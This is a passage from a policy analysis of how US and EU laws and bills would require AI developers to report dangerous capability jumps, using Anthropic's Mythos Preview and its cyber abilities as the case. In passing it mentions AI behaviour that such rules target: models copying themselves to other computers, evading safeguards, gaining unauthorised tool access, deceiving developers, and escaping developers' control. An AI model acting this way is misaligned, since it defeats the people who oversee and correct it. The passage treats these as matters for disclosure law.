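It is debatable whether these duties applied to Mythos Preview in April 2026. CMS thought Anthropic could probably use the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, instead emphasised the Code, which he said obliged Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. The two positions are compatible, because a company can promise more in a voluntary code than the law requires. But the Commission would have had a stronger claim to a report if Anthropic had put the model on sale in Europe.

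Regnier said in April that the Commission had "received certain information" from Anthropic, and Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed a briefing on the model's cyber abilities. These statements show that European officials learned something directly from the company. The Commission's published remarks in these accounts do not mention a notice under Article 52 or a model report under the Code, though either could exist without the public knowing.

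Officials then spent months asking for more. In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Later that month, Commission staff planned a trip to San Francisco to learn about the model and request access, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to let ENISA use the model. But on 1 July, after the American export ban, the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

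ENISA got access to a Mythos model about five months after Mythos was first announced, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Commission's power to enforce the systemic-risk duties began on 2 August, between the first Mythos announcement and ENISA's access. The Commission had said beforehand that it would use this power to get access to Mythos if necessary.

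The Commission has not said whether pressure from its new enforcement powers contributed to the change. The end of the American export controls may also have contributed, and OpenAI had been more willing to share from the start, having offered the Commission access to a new model in May. The enforcement powers probably helped a little, though they did not help in April, when the Commission could not yet enforce the duties that already applied to new models.

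Access to a model matters because a written report contains only what the developer chose to test and describe. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argued in June that the Act already covered most of the problem, and that the AI Office needed to be able to test offensive cyber abilities itself rather than rely on developers' statements. It also pointed out that a legal duty on a foreign developer does little once people have copied a downloadable model worldwide. Early notice is useful even then, because it gives infrastructure owners time to prepare for a model that no regulator can recall.

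### Why the amount of computing power is a poor trigger

All four laws use the number of training operations to determine which models they cover, and the state laws use no other criterion. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in a 2023 federal order that has since been revoked. Legislators had good reason to use this measure, because a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts but can only find out what a model can do afterwards. However, the number of operations no longer separates the most capable models from the rest.

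Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that December, so they are not frontier models under the three states' definitions. A company that has trained one larger model is a frontier developer, but its duties to report incidents, summarise internal risks and publish assessments concern its frontier models. If a smaller model escaped its developer's control and caused a death, California and Illinois would encourage the developer to report it but would not require it to.

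Kaplan said only "most," so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview was above or below the threshold. California's law may not have applied to the model that prompted the April 2026 briefings. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders who assumed the law covered a model may have been wrong, and a state official would have to ask the developer to be sure.

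The EU's lower threshold covers models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan's statement gives no reason to think that Anthropic's best models fall below that range. Anthropic recommends lowering the states' threshold tenfold, which would match the EU's. This would help now, but perhaps not for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, falling below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

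Those 15 months, counted from the day California's governor signed SB 53, end in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. By then, a developer could produce a model as capable as one at California's original threshold while staying just under the EU's. The estimate is an average across many kinds of benchmark. Progress in hacking may be faster or slower, but a somewhat slower rate would only delay the problem.

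The laws can also cover too many models. Developers keep spending more on training, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year, including many that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. But raising the thresholds would exempt more of the efficient, capable models. A regulator cannot solve both problems by choosing a different threshold, because an efficient new model may fall below any threshold that an outdated large one exceeds.

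*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power as a first filter to identify models that should be reported to the regulator and tested more closely. The regulator would then base its decisions on the test results. This is a sensible use of computing power if the threshold is low enough that the filter misses few dangerous models. The EU's law is closer to this design, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The states' laws have no such exception, and a developer's obligations can depend on a few extra weeks of training.

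California's statute also leaves a gap because it does not expressly count the computing power used to train another model whose answers the developer then used as training material. A company could train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and argue that only the smaller model's own training counted, even though the smaller model might learn many of the same skills.

California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered and whether developers can tell in advance that theirs will be. Both considerations favour counting operations, although Kaplan's remark about mistaken estimates shows that outsiders are not very good at estimating the count. The department can only advise, so the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ until legislators change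 it.

### The four laws applied to April 2026

The table assumes that Anthropic had discovered Mythos Preview's hacking skills and that nobody had yet used them to cause harm. "Onward warning" refers to what each law says about passing the report on.

| Law and report | Due in April 2026? | Deadline | Recipient | Onward warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident report | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Officials may share it with other government bodies |
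| California: internal-use summary | Yes, if the model passed 10²⁶ operations and Anthropic had assessed the risk | Three months, or the developer's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| California: published risk assessment | Yes, if the model passed 10²⁶ operations | By deployment | The public | Anyone can read it |
| New York: incident report | No; the law was not in force and would not have covered a capability | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | The office may share it with other government bodies |
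| Illinois: incident report | No; the governor had not signed the law, which would not have covered a capability | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Officials may share it with other government bodies |
| EU: systemic-risk notice | Probably, unless the exemption for testing applied | Two weeks after meeting the criteria | European Commission | No duty to warn infrastructure owners |
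| EU: serious-incident report | No | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | National authorities, where appropriate |
| EU Code: model report | Only if Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market | By the date it did so | AI Office | No duty to warn infrastructure owners |

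## Proposals for a duty to report capability jumps

The United States once had a federal reporting duty that could have covered a capability jump before it caused any harm. President Biden created it by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Researchers suggested improvements while the duty was in force, and members of Congress have since proposed replacements. Congress had enacted none of these when it recessed for the November 2026 elections.

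### The federal duty of 2023

Biden based his order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that are very good at tasks that could seriously endanger security or public health. Developers had to report how they trained these models, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give the initial thresholds as 10²⁶ training operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on genetic sequences.

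Because the order required developers to report test results, officials could have learned of a dangerous ability before anyone misused it. But the duty depended on computing power, so it might not cover an efficient model. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the main threshold. The order also left much of a report's content undefined. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

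*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* had warned in mid-2024 that the duty's legal basis was weak. The duty relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and a court might not have accepted it as the basis for a complex duty with no end date. The Commerce Department office that collected the reports was also not set up to share them widely with other agencies. The paper recommended that Congress write a stronger duty into law. This would also have made the duty more durable, because a president can revoke an executive order but cannot repeal a statute.

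### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The paper's own scheme, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, would work as follows.

1. Someone finds evidence of a dangerous ability and reports it. Developers would have a legal duty to report by a deadline. Outside evaluators, independent researchers and employees could also report, using a standard online form. The finder would tell both the developer and the coordinator, so a company could not keep an outsider's discovery from the government.
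2. The coordinator receives the report. It collects only the information it needs to decide who should handle the matter, which limits what a thief could steal from it.
3. The coordinator's staff check what kind of danger the evidence concerns and how urgent it is. They use a scale agreed in advance with developers and agencies, similar to one that security teams use for software flaws. Reports from developers and recognised experts carry an electronic signature that moves them up the queue.
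4. The coordinator alerts a working group of defenders. Each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, has its own group, led by a suitable agency and including companies and outside experts. The president and the National Security Council take charge if hundreds or thousands of lives are at stake.

Some abilities, such as a model copying itself to other computers, don't fall within any agency's remit. The coordinator would handle these itself until it found a more suitable body to take them on.

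The government could also order tests of other models of a similar scale to find out whether the ability was widespread, since an attacker may use a different model from the one reported. If officials had received a report on Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, they could have asked OpenAI and Google to run the same tests that month.

The paper considered several agencies that could house the coordinator, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, CISA and the government's AI testing institute. CISA had the best links to infrastructure owners, but it is a weaker candidate now that it has lost staff to cuts in 2025 and 2026 and waited nine weeks for Mythos Preview. Companies might speak more freely to the testing institute because it belongs to NIST, which is not a regulator.

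Kolt and colleagues focus on what each recipient should see. Developers would give details of a model's design, data and training only to the government. They would share evidence of dangerous abilities, near misses and safeguards with the government, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed some of its own, which gives companies a reason to take part. Reports to competitors could be anonymous, though a competitor might guess the source from the kind of test.

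The design is a sensible way to protect trade secrets. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories that would have to report, and the design reflects a developer's concerns. Infrastructure owners are not among the recipients. A hospital, for example, has no model tests to contribute, so it could not gain access through the exchange either.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley introduced an early successor to the 2023 duty in September 2025. His bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

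The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Congressman Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, is the closest proposal to a true duty to report a capability jump. PYMNTS reported that Moran described it as an early-warning mechanism. The bill's list of "reportable activity" includes capabilities as well as incidents. One item is "capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or critical infrastructure, at a scale or speed that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Others cover help with weapons of mass destruction and the ability to speed up AI research without prompting. Developers would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

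A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that there is something to report. It would have to report sooner if serious harm was imminent, and the department would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The report would have to state when the developer made the discovery, a date investigators lacked in the case of Mythos Preview. The maximum fine would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

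If this law had been in force and had covered Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report would have been due by 2 April at the latest, since the company knew about the jump by 26 March. If the company had understood the danger on 24 February, when staff began using the model widely, the deadline would have been 3 March. The fictional developer Tarn Labs would probably have had to report its March test result within a week.

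However, the bill may have a gap, because it covers only models that the commerce secretary has designated under thresholds set by regulation. If the secretary designated models one by one, a new model could go unreported because officials did not know it existed. To prevent this, the regulations would have to cover whole classes of models in advance, including unreleased ones.

Congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a broader bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that it shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from the 15 days in an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, to 72 hours. Three of its four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm, compared with one of four in the state laws. That would bring reports sooner, but a trigger that requires no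 harm does not necessarily cover an ability alone. California's, for example, requires a model to deceive its developer.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July 2026, one of two bills he pursued that year. It would make developers give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the government could only offer guidance based on its tests, and could not block a release or order changes. Incident reporting would be voluntary, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026).

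On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass his other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. A single objection defeats such a request, so the episode does not show how a vote would have gone. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. The Senate did pass another of his bills, on healthcare cybersecurity, which went to the House.

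Cruz's objection came the same day Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with Trump and the executives and pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Senate negotiations had also lost momentum. On 10 September, senators from both parties had seemed close to introducing an AI safety bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026), but by 29 September it was unclear whether they could do so before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

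Two weeks earlier, in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause had called for binding rules. It argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The coalition wanted government standards and compulsory independent audits, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The slow disclosures of that summer support the complaint about openness. But standards and audits would not by themselves ensure that a waterworks learned of a new danger, so Congress would need to add a reporting duty.

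### Recorded briefings

Ovais Rehman Shah's proposal on Notice & Comment is much narrower and would not need Congress. The Treasury, the bank regulators and CISA would issue joint guidance on meetings like the one with the bank chiefs on 7 April 2026. Three conditions would justify calling one:

- A credible technical assessment shows that a model is materially better than earlier technology at finding or exploiting software flaws.
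- There is evidence that someone has used this ability against software that supervised institutions actually run.
- Officials have determined that their existing channels are inadequate.

The head of each invited bank, energy company or healthcare organisation would have to attend in person. Each organisation would pass the agencies' confidential written summary to its board, and would then have to account for the warning in its regular cyber risk assessments.

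As support, Shah cites the Transportation Security Administration, which issued emergency cybersecurity directives for pipelines after the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 and had to keep revising them for two years because they did not specify procedures well enough. Agreeing on a procedure before the next emergency would take little effort, and officials could still call a meeting when the conditions were not met.

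Mythos Preview would probably have met the first two conditions, since Anthropic had compared it with an older model and found flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. The third leaves officials considerable discretion, because they could decide that a telephone call was adequate. The larger limitation is that nothing obliges a developer to tell officials about a model. Shah's guidance would improve what happens after a report, so it could complement Moran's bill but not replace it.

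| Proposal or former duty | What prompts a report or meeting | Who judges | Timing | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Training above a set number of operations | The developer | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Commerce Department |
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Evidence of a dangerous ability | Any finder | A deadline for developers, to be set in law | A coordinator, then working groups |
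| Moran's bill | A listed ability or incident | The developer | 7 days | Commerce Department, which may tell other agencies |
| Warner's July bill | A plan to put a frontier model on the market | NSA testers | At least 21 days before | NSA |
| Shah's guidance | The three conditions above | Financial regulators and CISA | A set period for the written summary | Large banks and selected energy and healthcare organisations |

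### Defining a jump so that two testers agree

Warner's July bill covers models that show, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, according to the text published by Sen. Warner's office (2026). The wording closely follows Biden's order. Experts interviewed in 2024 had already complained that definitions of this kind were too vague. Moran's phrase "materially enable or accelerate" has the same problem, although his bill directs the commerce secretary to describe the reportable categories clearly.

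A test score is more precise, but two testers can still disagree. Suppose a law required a report whenever a model took control of a test machine in at least 10 out of 100 attempts. If a model's true success rate was exactly 10%, two independent testers would get opposite answers about half the time by chance alone. They might also give the model different tools or different amounts of time. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds that companies' tests do not always work on each other's models. A law would therefore have to specify the tasks, tools, budget and number of attempts.

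Chance matters much less when the jump is large. A model with a true success rate of 20% would cross the same threshold in more than 99% of tests. Mythos Preview beat the older model by so much on Anthropic's Firefox test that the change would have crossed almost any reasonable threshold. Legislators should focus more on setting a threshold that everybody can test than on finding the perfect number.

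A rule that required developers to report a model only if it was twice as good as its predecessor could miss a danger that grows slowly. A developer could release four models, each 50% better than the last, without reporting any of them, and the fourth would be about five times as good as the model the developer started from. Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 feared this kind of gradual build-up. A simple remedy would be to compare each model with the last one the developer reported, so that small improvements eventually add up and trigger a report.

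Kolt and colleagues ask whether the duty should depend on a date, such as a set number of days before release, or on a level of capability. A date is easier to enforce but can come too late, since a laboratory may use a model internally for months before release. A capability threshold triggers a report earlier but is easier to dispute. The two work better together, with scheduled reports to record gradual progress and an additional report required within days of a sudden jump.

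Cyber abilities are the best place to start because testers can measure them safely on isolated machines. Proving that a model has other dangerous abilities may require breaking the law. For example, a tester could confirm that a model had designed a banned drug only by making the drug.

### The developer or an outside evaluator

The developer can report soonest because it runs the first tests. It also has the most to lose from reporting, and DuPont's decades of silence about PFOA show how a company can convince itself not to report an alarming result. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty might discourage a developer from testing thoroughly, since it cannot report capabilities it has not found.

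Under the Great American AI Act, outside auditors licensed by the government's AI testing centre would have looked for critical safety incidents, and the developer would have had to report any potential hazard they found or face a fine of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An auditor has less reason than the developer to play down a bad result, but may arrive months after the developer's own testers saw it and can examine only what the company provides.

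Government testing has a similar delay. Under Warner's July bill, Tarn could keep its March result to itself until 21 days before it put the model on the market. If it decided in May to release the model in June, the NSA might not receive it until two months or more after the first test.

No one party should have sole authority to decide whether a capability jump must be reported. The deadline should start when the developer reasonably believes a jump has occurred, and an outside evaluator who disagrees with the developer should be able to report directly to the government. The 2024 disclosure scheme allows this, though it notes that there was no established way to settle disagreements between evaluators and developers over how serious a finding was. Officials can receive the report before the disagreement is settled, then read both opinions and run the test again.

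### Avoiding a flood of reports

A duty limited to dangerous abilities would probably produce few reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates 100 to 1,000 a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and says a coordinator with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million could handle them. That seems plausible, since ten companies that each tested five abilities every quarter would have only 200 results a year, and many would show nothing new. By comparison, CISA's proposed incident rule covers about 316,000 organisations.

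Reports about a model's behaviour could be far more numerous. Moran's bill would also require a developer to report when a covered model tries to get around its safeguards or gain unauthorised access to a tool. The bill excludes behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it, but some behaviour in ordinary training or use would still have to be reported. OpenAI had billions of runs to search in the summer of 2026, and even a very rare behaviour could appear in them thousands of times. The daily fines would encourage lawyers to report every instance. The commerce secretary could prevent this by letting developers group similar events into one report and report minor ones on a schedule.

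Independent researchers and members of the public might send the most reports, and their reports might be the least reliable. The electronic signatures in the 2024 scheme would help the coordinator deal with urgent reports first, but the coordinator would still need to read the others, because an outsider might notice something the developer had missed or ignored.

### Warning small owners without helping attackers

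Secrecy helps defenders only while attackers don't know about a capability or can't get a model that has it. The 2024 disclosure scheme tries to prolong that period by telling only those who need to know. Telling thousands of waterworks and rural hospitals seems to work against this aim, because a message sent so widely will almost certainly leak.

But owners don't need to know what the government knows. The coordinator could keep the test results, manufacturers could get the details of flaws in their own equipment, and owners could get instructions that are safe to publish. In the Tarn case, a notice that a new model could take over pump controllers from four named manufacturers would help an attacker choose a target. Advice to turn off remote access to all pump controllers for the next month would protect Millbrook Water almost as well and reveal much less. WaterISAC sent its members similarly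 general advice in April 2026.

Officials would also have to choose which reports deserved such a notice. Staff at a utility that received 200 warnings a year would soon stop reading them, and disconnecting equipment may mean that a technician has to drive to every pump. It makes sense to warn owners when they can do something useful straight away, or when attackers are likely to gain the ability before manufacturers can repair the equipment.

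Moran's bill does not require anyone to send these notices. It lets the Commerce Department share reports with other agencies and lets those agencies use them to prevent harm, so officials could choose to send a warning. A stronger bill would name the agency responsible and set it a deadline. For example, it could give the agency a week to decide whether to warn owners and require it to record its reasons. If the agency decided against a warning and an attack followed, the record would show why.

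### Objections to a legal duty

Companies worry most that reporting would expose their secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing requirements could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk, according to ArcaMax. NetChoice supported the bill in general but objected to these terms. A narrow report could largely address the objection, because officials can understand what a model can do without knowing how the company trained it. Anthropic voluntarily published much of this information about Mythos Preview's capabilities.

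Developers also fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Moran's bill would bar courts from accepting a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and would bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer or punish it for anything except breaking the reporting law. People could still sue using evidence they had obtained independently. This protection should encourage honesty, but it may go too far. If a report revealed that a laboratory was careless with a dangerous model, a regulator might struggle to act on the problem. The bill does let agencies use the information to reduce a risk to the public, but a court would have to decide how to distinguish that from regulating the developer.

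Opponents can also point out that a duty binds only developers subject to American law. The cost of matching today's most capable models keeps falling, so a foreign company or a small newcomer may soon have the same ability and report nothing. This weakens the case for a duty meant to control models, but early warning becomes more valuable when no government can stop an ability from spreading. Kolt and colleagues note that developers hesitate to disclose risks unless their competitors do the same. A duty may remove this obstacle among American companies by requiring all of them to disclose.

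The argument that private channels are faster and franker is strongest against a duty to file a long, polished report, and much weaker if the developer only has to send a short notice within seven days and can telephone first.

The most serious objection is that the government might not use the reports it received. Officials had private warnings about Mythos Preview by the end of March 2026, yet many infrastructure owners had to rely on public sources, and the Five Eyes agencies did not warn the public until late June. A new duty would have added a dated document to those warnings, but it might not have prompted anyone to act. Congress would therefore have to pay for people to read the reports and require them to respond. It has not yet done this for the 2023 duty or any successor.
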